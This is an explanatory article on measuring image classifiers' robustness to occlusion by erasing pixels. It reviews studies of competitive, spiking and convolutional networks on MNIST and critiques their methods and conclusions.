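# Measuring Classifier Robustness to Occlusion by Erasing Pixels

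## What an erasure test is and what it is meant to measure

An erasure test measures how well an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, works when part of the picture is missing. The experimenter removes a growing share of the pixels from a set of test images, runs the classifier on the damaged images, and plots the share of correct labels against the share of pixels removed. The test simulates occlusion, such as when a tree stands in front of a car or smoke drifts across a building. Some researchers also use photographs of real obstructions, but datasets with annotated occlusion are scarce, as Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt note in *OASIC* (2026), and researchers can't increase a real tree's coverage from exactly 20 per cent to 25.

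A classifier gives each image a label from a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "truck". It learns to do so from a training set of labelled images. The experimenter then measures its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. The experimenter compares this accuracy with the chance level, c, which is the accuracy of guessing. When classes are equally common, c is 1 divided by the number of classes, so it is 50 per cent for two classes, 10 per cent for ten and 0.1 per cent for a thousand. An accuracy of 12 per cent is therefore barely above chance on a ten-class problem but 120 times the chance level on a thousand-class problem.

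### The procedure

In the basic version of the test, the experimenter first trains the classifier on intact images only. They then choose an erasure level, p, which is the share of pixels to remove, and pick a mask for each test image. The mask is the set of pixel positions to erase.

Something has to go into those positions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, contrast images with text, where one can simply delete a word. An image is a full grid of numbers, and a convolutional network (described below) needs the whole grid as its input, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it. The colour or pattern that the experimenter writes there is the fill value, often black or a mid-grey. If m is 1 at the erased positions and 0 everywhere else, x is the original image and v the fill value, the damaged image is

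x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · v

The classifier labels every damaged image, and the experimenter counts the correct labels:

A(p) = (test images labelled correctly at level p) ÷ (all test images)

The erasure curve is a plot of A(p) against p, measured at many levels of erasure. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) erased from 0 to 100 per cent of the image in steps of 5 percentage points, which gives 21 points per curve.

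The left end of the curve is the clean accuracy, A0 = A(0), the score on unaltered images. At the right end, a plain fill has replaced every pixel, so all the test images are the same blank rectangle and a deterministic classifier gives them all the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of the test set with that label, which is exactly c if the classes are equally common. Between the two ends the curve usually falls, but not necessarily smoothly or at every step.

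A value of p is hard to interpret without knowing which pixels it is a share of. In *A Neural Spiking Approach Compared to Deep Feedforward Networks*, Larisch, Teichmann and Hamker (2019) erased only the lit pixels of handwritten digits, meaning those with a value above zero. If a digit has 150 lit pixels in an image of 784, erasing 20 per cent of the lit pixels removes 30, which is under 4 per cent of the image. Erasing 20 per cent of the whole image would remove 157 pixels, more than the digit has.

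Comparisons between models also need to account for variation in masks and training runs. Larisch and colleagues made one damaged copy of the test set per erasure level and ran every model on the same copy, so that no model got easier masks. They also trained each network five times and averaged the results, because two training runs of one design do not give identical networks. Random masks also make results vary. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, averaged five runs wherever they chose the erased regions at random. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once, with fixed random seeds, so small gaps between their curves deserve less weight.

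### The images and the models

Most work on erasure curves uses a few standard datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats and trucks. ImageNet is much larger and harder. Its photographs fall into 1,000 categories and are commonly scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, and its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. The chance level is 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 10 per cent on MNIST, where the classes are slightly uneven and a network that labels everything "1" scores 11.35 per cent. An ImageNet picture at this size has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so the same erasure level can be a very different kind of damage on each.

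Three types of classifier come up repeatedly.

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the pattern in the weights, for instance a vertical edge. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. This region is 3 × 3 pixels in a first layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 5 × 5 after a second such layer, and larger with each layer after that. Because the same kernel runs over every position, a kernel that responds to the edge of a door will also respond to the edge of a pasted black square.

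A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. The models that Naseer and colleagues tested divide a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, so dropping 100 patches removes 51 per cent of the image. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It then updates the tokens by attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. The network computes these weights from the content of each image, whereas a convolutional network's kernels stay the same for every image. Attention also lets distant parts of an object influence each other from the first layer on. In a convolutional network, they can do so only in later layers, where the receptive fields are wide enough.

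Spiking networks are closer to biology, with units that exchange brief pulses called spikes. Incoming spikes push a unit's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks away over time. When it crosses a threshold, the unit fires a spike and resets. In the network that Larisch and colleagues built, a brighter pixel makes its input unit fire more often, up to 125 times a second. The experimenters presented a piece of the image for 125 milliseconds, counted the spikes from each unit in the next layer, and passed the counts to a linear classifier, which output a digit. They fitted the classifier once, on intact training images, and used it unchanged at every erasure level.

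### Lost information and added distraction

An occluder hides part of the object and adds something else to the picture. Gijzen and colleagues treat these as separate root causes of failure. In one experiment, they tested a vision transformer trained on unobstructed photographs to distinguish 196 types of car, covering growing shares of the test images with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. Accuracy fell in every case, but vegetation and rubble reduced it more than grey did at the same level of coverage, so the extra loss must have come from the occluder's appearance. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network also support this explanation. Under grey cover, these regions stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car, but under vegetation or rubble they often moved onto the occluder.

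The grey curve doesn't quite separate the effect of lost information from that of distraction, because a grey blob is also a pattern, with a colour and an outline that were not in the network's training data. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors caused by the erased region's appearance rather than by the missing content, and plain fills can cause it too.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary classifiers that sort pictures into cats and trucks. Model A recognises cats only by their pointy ears, while model B uses the whole animal. When the ears are hidden, model A mislabels the cat and model B still gets it right, which is the result one would want from a robustness test. But suppose the experimenter hides the ears with a large rectangle, and model B has learned from its training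 data to associate strong horizontal and vertical edges with trucks. Model B then also labels the cat a truck.

On a test set of half cats and half trucks, both models would then label every image "truck" and score 50 per cent, which is chance. Model A would fail on the cats because the evidence it needed was gone, whereas Model B would still have plenty of evidence but fail because the rectangle added false evidence for "truck". Accuracy can't distinguish these two causes, and here the list of errors can't either, because every error is a cat labelled "truck".

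The experimenter could separate them with a second measurement, covering the same ears with something that has no straight edges. Model B should then recover and model A should not. With more than two classes, errors that are concentrated in one class suggest that the fill resembles that class, an effect Marcu and Prügel-Bennett call data interference.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett would still call model B robust to occlusion, since no missing feature caused its mistake. That follows if robustness means tolerance of lost information. Someone deciding whether to use model B with a camera that looks through a fence may not care whether mistakes come from missing features or from distraction, because the fence's straight edges could cause the same mistake. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett accept a version of this point. They say that testing against specific objects could be safer where the possible occluders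 are few and known in advance, as in some factories and clinics. The distinction matters most when a result must apply to other obstructions, or when someone wants to repair the model. Software can find an occluder and paint it grey, as Gijzen and colleagues do, which removes much of the distraction but does not restore the part of the object hidden behind it.

### Two lookalikes

Deletion curves also plot a classifier's output against the share of pixels removed, but they are used to evaluate an explanation of the classifier's decision. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes pixels in order of importance, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and treats a fast fall in the output as evidence that the explanation is good. Deletion tests and erasure tests can be very similar. For example, the deletion test in *EvalAttAI* (2023) records accuracy while removing pixels in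 5 per cent steps.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to force an error. In *Adversarial Patch*, for example, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a printed sticker to change a network's output for a photograph of a banana on a table from "banana" to "toaster". The fill in an erasure test, by contrast, is not optimised against any model.

### What researchers use the curve for

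Researchers use erasure curves to find out how much of an image they can hide before recognition fails, which of several models tolerates more erasure, and why.

Occlusion robustness is usually defined as how much information a model can lose and still classify as well as before (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett), which is close to how much of the image one can hide. Testing at a single erasure level measures this poorly. Van Woerden and colleagues object that accuracy at a few fixed levels conceals whether a model degrades gradually or drops suddenly at some threshold. For example, two models that both score 60 per cent with half the image erased may have lost accuracy steadily from the start, or lost almost none until just before that point. Anyone who has to set a safe operating limit needs to know which.

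Accuracy on erased images also depends on how much anyone could recognise from what remains. If the visible fragment fits a dozen classes equally well, a wrong label doesn't show that the model is fragile. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) asked people to label occluded images and used their accuracy to estimate what a hypothetical optimal model would score. How far a network falls below that estimate is a better measure of its weakness than the raw drop from A0. The estimate is only as good as the observers, who may not know all the classes the network was trained to label.

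Ranking models by their robustness to erasure is often difficult. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent after erasure, and another's falls from 80 to 58. The first model is more accurate both before and after erasure, but the second loses fewer points. Accuracy curves can also cross, so one model may be more accurate at a low erasure level and less accurate at a high one.

The hardest thing to learn from a curve is why it has its shape. Two off-the-shelf models usually differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could explain a gap between their curves. Van Woerden and colleagues reduced these differences by comparing convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, at roughly equal size (150 to 178 million parameters). Larisch and colleagues reduced them further by measuring the curve of a single trained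 network before and after switching off its inhibitory connections, through which active units suppress others. Inhibition is the obvious cause of any change in the curve because everything else about the network stayed the same, but the network had learned its other connections with inhibition in place, so some of the change could come from running it in a state it never trained in.

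## Erasing handwritten digits in five per cent steps: the 2015 protocol and its results

Two of the researchers who ran that inhibition experiment had run a similar one four years earlier, on simpler networks. In *Competition improves robustness against loss of information*, Kermani Kolankeh, Teichmann and Hamker (2015) wanted a better way to judge models of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Researchers usually judged such a model by whether its units learned to respond to the same patterns as recorded cells, mostly edges at particular angles. Several different algorithms could pass that test, so the group also tested how well a model's output survives the loss of part of its input. They compared four algorithms that differ in how their units compete, meaning how active units reduce the activity of others, and concluded that competition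 makes recognition more robust.

### The protocol

1. Shrink the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 12 × 12 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels around it.
2. Make twelve damaged copies of the 10,000 test images, at erasure levels from 5 to 60 per cent of the digit's pixels in steps of 5, and keep the intact set as a thirteenth.
3. In each digit of a damaged copy, pick that share of the non-zero pixels at random and set them to zero. Draw new positions for every digit and leave the background alone.
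4. Whiten every image (explained below). Store the positive and the negative values as two separate lists of 144 numbers, which gives an input of 288 numbers.
5. Train each of the four algorithms, with 288 units apiece, on intact training images.
6. Fit a linear classifier to the outputs that the trained algorithm produces for the intact training images. The group used linear discriminant analysis, which scores each digit class by a weighted sum of the outputs.
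7. Run all thirteen test sets through the algorithm and the classifier and count the correct labels. Repeat everything ten times from different starting weights.

The paper places the erasure before the whitening but doesn't specify whether it came before or after the shrinking. The order matters because each pixel of the small image covers about 5.4 pixels of the large one. If the group erased pixels first, the averaging partly filled each hole from its neighbours, so a lost pixel only slightly dims the stroke. If they shrank the images first, each erased pixel leaves a large, complete gap. Erasing 40 per cent of the pixels could therefore be fairly mild or quite severe.

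The "non-zero" criterion is also loose, because it includes the grey pixels at the edges of MNIST strokes. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE of handwritten digits*, attribute these grey edges to the smoothing they applied when they resized the original black-and-white scans. Erasing a faint edge pixel counts as much towards the erasure level as erasing one in the middle of a stroke, but does much less damage.

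### Whitening, and white pixels

Whitening in this protocol is a filter and has nothing to do with painting pixels white. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar values, so most of an image's energy lies in its low spatial frequencies, the slow changes from light to dark. A whitening filter evens this out, and the name comes from white noise, which has equal power at every frequency. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, give a filter of this kind, which multiplies the component at frequency f by

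R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴)

The factor f boosts fine detail, and the exponential cuts off the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts. The filter is zero at f = 0, so it removes the image's average brightness and leaves both positive and negative values. Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues took their method from a later paper by the same pair. They kept the positive and negative values separate to imitate cells between the eye and V1, some of which respond to a light spot on a dark surround and others to a dark spot on a light surround.

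Erasing a pixel means setting it to zero, but sources differ on whether zero is white or black. Some later work describes erasure as placing white pixels, which matches the MNIST file format, where LeCun and colleagues define 0 as white background and 255 as black ink. The 2015 paper describes the same zeros as a black background.

An erased stroke pixel is identical to a pixel that never had ink on it, so nothing in the image marks where information is missing. A grey square on a photograph, by contrast, looks like an obstruction. The filter runs after the erasure, so a hole in a stroke produces a response at its borders, but a real gap in the handwriting would produce the same response. The network therefore receives missing pixels as blank, with no signal that their values are unknown. Other fill values behave differently, and a later section compares them.

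### How much of the image is missing

The earlier example of a digit with 150 lit pixels out of 784 matches the MNIST average given in *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014). For such a digit, each 5 per cent step in the 2015 test is about 1 per cent of the image, and the highest level, 60 per cent of the lit pixels, is about 90 pixels or 11.5 per cent of the image. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives a similar average, with background making up 81.3 per cent of the image, and a range of 75.1 to 90 per cent across digits. Sixty per cent of the lit pixels is therefore 15 per cent of the image for the digits with the most lit pixels and 6 per cent for those with the fewest. These figures are for the 28 × 28 originals. Shrinking blurs the strokes, so lit pixels probably make up a larger share of the 12 × 12 versions.

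### Four algorithms and how their units compete

Each algorithm turns the input x, a list of 288 numbers, into an output y, the activities of its 288 units. In the formulas below, ⊗ and ⊘ mean multiplying and dividing entry by entry, and a raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

FastICA (fast independent component analysis) treats the input as a mixture of independent sources, x = Vy, and looks for the matrix W that undoes the mixing:

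y = Wx

During training, FastICA adjusts W to make the distribution of each output as unlike a bell curve as possible. Mixtures of independent sources tend towards a bell curve, so outputs far from one are likely to be single sources. After training, W is fixed and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. No unit's activity affects any other's, so FastICA serves as the case without competition between units.

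Non-negative matrix factorisation also rebuilds the input from learned patterns, but allows only additions. With the training images as the columns of a matrix X, it looks for patterns V and activities Y, all zero or positive, such that VY is close to X. The sparse version that the group used comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. It alternates between two updates:

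V ← V ⊗ (XYᵀ) ⊘ (VYYᵀ)

Y ← Y − μVᵀ(VY − X)

Here μ is a small step size. The difference VY − X is the part of the reconstruction that exceeds the input. If one unit already accounts for a stroke, little is left to explain there, and other units that match the same stroke gain little. This is competition by subtraction. After each step the algorithm moves Y to the nearest values with a chosen sparseness, which for a list of n numbers is

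sparseness = (√n − Σ|yᵢ| ÷ √Σyᵢ²) ÷ (√n − 1)

This is 0 when all the numbers are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. Hoyer imposes the constraint on each pattern's activity across all the images, so it limits how often a pattern is active and only indirectly limits how many patterns are active for one image.

Predictive coding/biased competition (PC/BC) divides where the factorisation subtracts. It builds on divisive input modulation, an algorithm that Spratling, De Meyer and Kompass (2009), in *Unsupervised Learning of Overlapping Image Components Using Divisive Input Modulation*, derived after showing that non-negative factorisation is mathematically related to networks that compete through negative feedback. The network repeats two steps, 200 times for each test image:

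e = x ⊘ (ε₁ + Vᵀy)

y ← (ε₂ + y) ⊗ We

The term Vᵀy is the network's current reconstruction of the input, and ε₁ and ε₂ are tiny numbers that prevent division by zero and dead units. The reconstruction is too weak where an entry of e is above 1 and too strong where it is below 1.

A toy case with two input pixels, both equal to 1, shows how the units compete. Unit A represents both pixels, with weights of ½ and ½ in W and 1 and 1 in V. Unit B represents only the first, with weights of 1 and 0 in both W and V. Both units start at 0.5. The reconstruction is then 1 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so e is (1, 2), and the update raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. After two more rounds, A is 0.83 and B is 0.33. With further rounds, A approaches 1 and B approaches 0, so A alone comes to account for both pixels, including the one B also represents.

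Erasing the second pixel changes its entry in e to 0. In the first round, A falls to 0.25 while B stays at 0.5, and B ends up as the only active unit. The erased pixel has counted as evidence against the correct pattern. Scattered erasure reduces this problem in a real digit because every pattern that fits the digit loses roughly the same share of its support.

The paper prints the learning rule for the weights as W ← W ⊗ {(1 + βy)[eᵀ − 1]}, where β is the learning rate. This can't be quite right, because it would set every weight to zero when the reconstruction is perfect, while according to the text the weights then stay the same. Moving one bracket gives W ← W ⊗ {1 + βy[eᵀ − 1]}, which fits that description.

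The Hebbian network is the most like a piece of cortex. Its units send each other inhibitory signals through lateral connections, and Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues give the internal state m of unit j as

τ dmⱼ/dt = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ − Σₖ f(cₖⱼrₖ) − r̄ⱼ − mⱼ

The first sum is the drive from the input. The second is the inhibition from every other unit k, which depends on that unit's activity r and the connection strength c. The function f makes strong inhibition disproportionately stronger. The term r̄ is a slow average of the unit's own activity and works like a rising threshold. A unit's activity is zero when m is below 0, equals m when m is between 0 and 1, and levels off towards 1.5 when m is above 1.

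The input weights follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when its input and its unit are active together, with a correction that stops the weights from growing without limit. The lateral connections follow an anti-Hebbian rule, which makes two units inhibit each other more strongly the more often they are active together. The group examined ten random units and found that each most strongly inhibited units with similar weights, mostly ones that represented the same digit.

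### The curves

None of the four methods was clearly ahead on intact digits, but their accuracies diverged as the erasure level rose. PC/BC did best, though it beat the second-placed Hebbian network only slightly and only at the larger erasure levels. Sparse factorisation came third, and its accuracy fell faster and faster as erasure increased. FastICA did no better than the linear classifier on the raw data. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't tabulate them.

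The ten repetitions are only a limited check on these curves. Accuracy varied little between runs for PC/BC and the Hebbian network, and not at all for the other two methods, which the paper describes as deterministic. Fresh masks would have changed even a deterministic method's score slightly, so the masks must have been the same in all ten runs. This hardly matters with 10,000 separately masked digits, because the random choice of masks should shift accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point. But Hoyer's published algorithm begins from random matrices, so the lack of variation also suggests that sparse factorisation started from the same matrices every time, which would make its curve effectively the result of a single run.

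The group also varied the sparseness of the factorisation, trying 0 (no constraint), 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The best setting was 0.85, while no constraint and very high sparseness lowered the curve. They chose 0.85 using the erased test images, which slightly favours the method, but the method still came third.

They then switched off competition in the two leading methods by setting all the lateral connections in the Hebbian network to zero and stopping PC/BC after its first iteration. They refitted the linear classifier to each altered model so that it would not fail merely because the outputs had changed. Both models now performed worse than the raw data, and the Hebbian network, previously behind PC/BC, was slightly ahead.

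### Does competition cause the robustness?

Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues argue by elimination that the difference in accuracy under erasure must come from how the units interact, since all four methods learned patterns shaped like whole digits and so extract similar information from the input. They add that FastICA's patterns look more like digits than most of those from sparse factorisation, yet give lower accuracy under erasure. The ablation shows directly that the two best models depend on competition between their units.

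The ablation establishes this for these trained networks. It is weaker evidence that every network needs competition, because switching competition off also changes other things.

In PC/BC, the first iteration from a fixed starting point is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear classifier can do no better on a weighted sum than on the inputs themselves, and it does worse if the sum discards information. FastICA is also a linear transformation. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same labels before and after any invertible linear transformation, so FastICA could hardly have improved on its input at any erasure level. Both "no competition" cases therefore also lack non-linearity, and their poor curves don't show which absence was responsible.

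The Hebbian network is a better test because its units still have a threshold and a ceiling without lateral connections. It still fell below the raw data but, like the spiking network described earlier, it had never trained without inhibition. Without inhibition, the same weights may drive many units to their ceiling, where they differ little, and refitting the classifier can't recover the lost differences. Retraining without inhibition would not be a clean control either, because inhibition also pushes Hebbian units to learn different patterns, and without it many would learn much the same one.

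Stopping PC/BC after one of its 200 iterations also removes repeated processing of any kind. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Recognition of Partially Occluded Objects*, Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2020) compared networks with different combinations of bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections on two datasets of occluded objects. They found an advantage for recurrent networks, whose units feed their output back into the processing of the same image. Part of what PC/BC lost could be this more general benefit of recurrence.

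The sparseness sweep may be the best evidence in the paper, although it is used there mainly to pick a setting. It varies the strength of one competitive constraint within a single algorithm and relearns the patterns each time, so they always match the constraint. The result supports a moderate amount of competition because, as the paper notes, a code with too few active units loses useful information.

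The ranking of the top three methods is harder to interpret. The authors suggest that PC/BC beats sparse factorisation because it divides instead of subtracting. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* offers some theoretical support. It argues that subtracting predictions is optimal only if the noise in each input has the same variance whatever the input's average strength, and that division suits noise whose variance grows in proportion to the signal. Erasure is closer to the second kind, because it leaves background pixels unchanged and changes bright pixels more than faint ones. If each lit pixel of value x disappears with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)x². However, the two methods also differ in their learning rules and in how they enforce sparseness, and the authors did not test division separately.

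*Filter competition results in more robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gao and Spratling, 2025) extends the idea to larger networks. It reports that making a convolutional network's filters compete improves its robustness, which suggests that the benefit is not confined to single-layer models of digits.

### Why the most stable code was not the most accurate

The group also measured how far erasure changes a model's output before it reaches a classifier. They took the cosine of the angle between the model's outputs for a digit before and after erasure. A cosine of 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table lists the cosines alongside the sparseness of each method's output on intact digits.

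| Method | Cosine, 20% of digit pixels erased | Cosine, 40% of digit pixels erased | Sparseness of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastICA | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Sparse factorisation | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| PC/BC | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Hebbian network | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues read the table as agreeing with the accuracy curves except for the Hebbian network, which has the most stable output although PC/BC is more accurate. The tie at 40 per cent is another mismatch, because PC/BC ranked well above sparse factorisation but was no more stable.

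Neither mismatch is very surprising, because the cosine measures how far an output moves, whereas accuracy depends on whether it crosses the boundary to another digit. A network that gave the same output for every image would have a perfect cosine of 1 but an accuracy of about 10 per cent. Conversely, suppose PC/BC has one unit for a 7 with a crossbar and another for a plain 7. Erasing the crossbar would shift activity from one unit to the other, so the cosine would drop sharply, but the label would still be 7.

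The type of code also affects the cosines. If k of the 288 units were equally active and the rest inactive, a sparseness of 0.89 would correspond to about 8 active units and 0.80 to about 18. Outputs that are never negative overlap more by chance when more of them are active, so the Hebbian network probably starts with an advantage on this measure. FastICA's outputs can be negative and cancel, which lowers its cosines. A fairer test would compare each cosine with the typical cosine between two different digits under the same method.

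### What one set of digits leaves untested

MNIST is unusually favourable to this kind of model. LeCun and colleagues scaled every digit to fit a 20 × 20 box and centred it by its centre of mass, so the strokes usually line up with a unit's stored template of the whole digit. Objects in photographs vary in size and position, and a single layer of templates would fail on them even with no pixels erased. MNIST's backgrounds are also empty, so the units compete only over which digit explains the ink, and the test doesn't measure whether the model can separate an object from clutter.

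The protocol also tested only one type of damage, scattered single-pixel holes. These leave some evidence from every part of the digit, which a network that compares whole patterns can use well. A block over the top half of a 9 would remove the loop, and the 2015 curves don't show which method would be most accurate in that case.

The least secure inference is from these results to the brain. The 2015 paper presents them as evidence that lateral inhibition and similar mechanisms underlie the robustness of cortical recognition, even within a single layer. The paper does show that the Hebbian network learns edge detectors like those in V1 when it trains on natural images. But the networks in the erasure test had trained on digits, and their units had become templates for whole digits, unlike V1 cells.

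## A spiking network and two convolutional networks on the same test

In 2019, Larisch and colleagues ran the 2015 erasure test on two convolutional networks and a spiking network that had learned edge detectors from natural scenes instead of templates of whole digits. The spiking network was more robust than one convolutional network and less robust than the other.

### The three networks

The spiking network takes an 18 × 18 image patch as input. Positive and negative values go to separate input units, as in 2015, for a total of 648. These connect to 324 excitatory neurons, whose spikes push other neurons towards firing, and 81 inhibitory ones. The visual cortex has the same 4:1 ratio. The group trained the network without labels on 400,000 whitened patches of natural scenes. Excitatory connections grew or shrank depending on the timing of spikes and the voltage of the receiving neuron.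 Inhibitory connections grew when the receiving neuron fired often.

An MNIST image is larger than this input, so the group cut each one into four overlapping patches, one from each corner. They presented every patch ten times, averaged each excitatory neuron's spike count, and joined the averages into a list of 4 × 324 = 1,296 numbers. A linear support vector machine then chose the digit. This type of classifier sets its weights to leave the widest possible margin between the training examples of different classes.

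The smaller convolutional network was a version of LeNet 5, an early design for reading digits. It has two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 kernels, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. Two fully connected layers then produce the label. During training, dropout set a random half of the second pooling layer's outputs to zero at each step. The larger network, VGG13, is the 16-layer VGG16 without its last three convolutional layers, because MNIST images are too small for the full version. It had no dropout. Both networks learned from labelled digits.

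### The results

On intact digits, the spiking network scored 98.08 per cent (192 errors on the 10,000 test images), LeNet 5 scored 99.24 per cent (76 errors) and VGG13 scored 99.41 per cent (59 errors). With 25 per cent of the lit pixels erased, VGG13 was the most accurate, followed by the spiking network and then LeNet 5. The paper gives this order but prints no accuracies for erased digits. LeNet 5 therefore fell behind the spiking network somewhere before 25 per cent.

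The spiking network's result falls between those of the two convolutional networks, so neither type consistently outperforms the other on this test. The two convolutional networks also differ more from each other than either does from the spiking network.

Switching off inhibition lowered the spiking network's clean accuracy to 96.81 per cent and made its accuracy fall faster as pixels were erased, consistent with the 2015 result. Larisch and colleagues don't say whether they refitted the support vector machine for this condition, but 96.81 per cent would be surprisingly high if they hadn't.

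They then altered the convolutional networks to find out what made them more or less robust.

| Version | LeNet 5, clean accuracy | VGG13, clean accuracy | Effect on robustness to erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete network | 99.24% | 99.41% | – |
| First layer only | 98.10% | 97.29% | LeNet 5 slightly better, VGG13 worse |
| 64 kernels in first layer | 99.38% | 99.44% | None, or slightly worse |
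| 96 kernels in first layer | 99.42% | 99.43% | None, or slightly worse |
| 9 × 9 kernels | 99.03% | 99.41% | LeNet 5 better, VGG13 about the same |
| 18 × 18 kernels | 98.77% | 99.32% | LeNet 5 better, VGG13 about the same |

To test the first layers, Larisch and colleagues connected the trained first layer directly to a new ten-unit output layer and trained only the new connections. Both first layers have 32 kernels of 3 × 3 pixels, but their curves differed. They infer that the rest of a network influences what its first layer learns, because the error signal passes through all the other layers before reaching it.

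### Why a larger kernel might help

Larisch and colleagues attribute LeNet 5's improvement to larger kernels. Three erased pixels are 33 per cent of the input to a 3 × 3 kernel but only 3.7 per cent of the input to a 9 × 9 kernel, so the larger kernel's output should change much less.

This compares the kernels at the same number of erased pixels, whereas the test fixes the share. A 9 × 9 kernel covers nine times as many pixels, so at any given erasure level it also loses nine times as many on average. Suppose that m lit pixels lie under a kernel and that each disappears independently with probability p. The expected number lost is pm, so the expected share lost is p for a kernel of any size. What shrinks in a larger kernel is the variation around p:

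standard deviation of the share lost = √(p(1 − p) ÷ m)

If every pixel under the kernel is lit, m is 9, 81 or 324 for kernels 3, 9 or 18 pixels wide. At p = 0.25 the standard deviations are then 0.144, 0.048 and 0.024. A 3 × 3 kernel loses at least a third of its input about 40 per cent of the time, and a 9 × 9 kernel about 6 per cent.

Larger kernels may well help, but by spreading the loss evenly rather than reducing it. Nearly every output of a large kernel falls by about a quarter, so the digit becomes fainter but keeps its shape. With small kernels, some outputs vanish while their neighbours stay intact, which changes the pattern that later layers receive.

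The exact numbers depend on assumptions that MNIST doesn't meet. An average digit has only about 150 lit pixels, so a kernel can't cover 324 lit pixels. About 37.5 per cent of the pixels in the 20 × 20 box around the digit are lit, and at that density the standard deviations rise to 0.236, 0.079 and 0.039. The pixels also don't disappear independently, because the experimenter erases a fixed share of each digit. A kernel that covered the whole digit would lose the same share every time, so the formula overstates the variation for the largest kernels.

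The formula also treats every pixel as contributing equally to the output. For a kernel with weights wᵢ over pixels of value xᵢ, the standard deviation relative to the undamaged output is

√(p(1 − p)) × √Σ(wᵢxᵢ)² ÷ |Σwᵢxᵢ|

This formula reduces to the simpler formula when all the products wᵢxᵢ are equal. An edge detector has positive and negative weights, which partly cancel in the denominator, so its output can vary much more than the simpler formula predicts.

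None of this explains why VGG13 gained nothing from larger kernels. It may already combine information over wide areas by stacking small kernels. In LeNet 5, a unit at the end of the convolutional part has a receptive field of 10 × 10 pixels. In VGG13, if its early layers follow the standard VGG16 design, the receptive field covers the whole digit by the third group of convolutional layers. If so, the benefit of larger kernels should fade as layers are added, which could be tested with networks of intermediate depth.

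The averaging also fails when neighbouring pixels disappear together. In *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026) laid diagonal black stripes over MNIST digits, which erases ink because the background is also black. When the stripes were as wide as the gaps between them, they covered about half the image whatever their width, and LeNet 5 scored 97.4 per cent with one-pixel stripes, 78.8 per cent with three-pixel stripes and 17.8 per cent with ten-pixel stripes. A ten-pixel stripe can cover every pixel under a small kernel, so the kernel has nothing left to average.

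A kernel's structure matters as well as its size. In an earlier study, *Enhancing CNNs robustness to occlusions with bioinspired filters for border completion*, Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2025) placed four fixed 7 × 7 filters, each containing a bar at a different angle, in front of LeNet 5. As a control, they built a second network with four random filters of the same size. The network with bars did better under stripes than both the control and the plain LeNet 5, except when the stripes hid most of the digit. Both modified networks had the same kernel size and number of weights, so this result supports Larisch and colleagues' suggestion that the structure of the filters matters.

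The 2026 study covered more datasets and added grids of black lines, but it compared the bar filters only with plain LeNet 5. The gains were uneven. On MNIST, the filters raised accuracy from 78.8 to 83.9 per cent under the three-pixel stripes but lowered it from 88.2 to 85.9 per cent under a one-pixel grid.

### What else differed between the networks

The 2019 networks differed in at least five ways besides the use of spikes, and any of them could have moved a curve.

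| Difference | Spiking network | Convolutional networks | Control experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Unlabelled natural scenes | Labelled digits | Train the spiking network on patches of digits |
| Readout | Support vector machine on averaged spike counts | Fully connected layers, trained together with the kernels | Fit the same support vector machine to the convolutional features |
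| Dropout | None | LeNet 5 only | Train each convolutional network with and without it |
| Overlapping views | Four patches, ten presentations each | One whole image | Give the convolutional networks the same four patches and join their outputs |
| Depth | One layer of excitatory neurons | Several layers | Add a second spiking layer, and compare single layers with each other |

Dropout probably doesn't explain why LeNet 5 came last. It removes random values during training, much as erasure removes random pixels during testing, so one would expect it to help.

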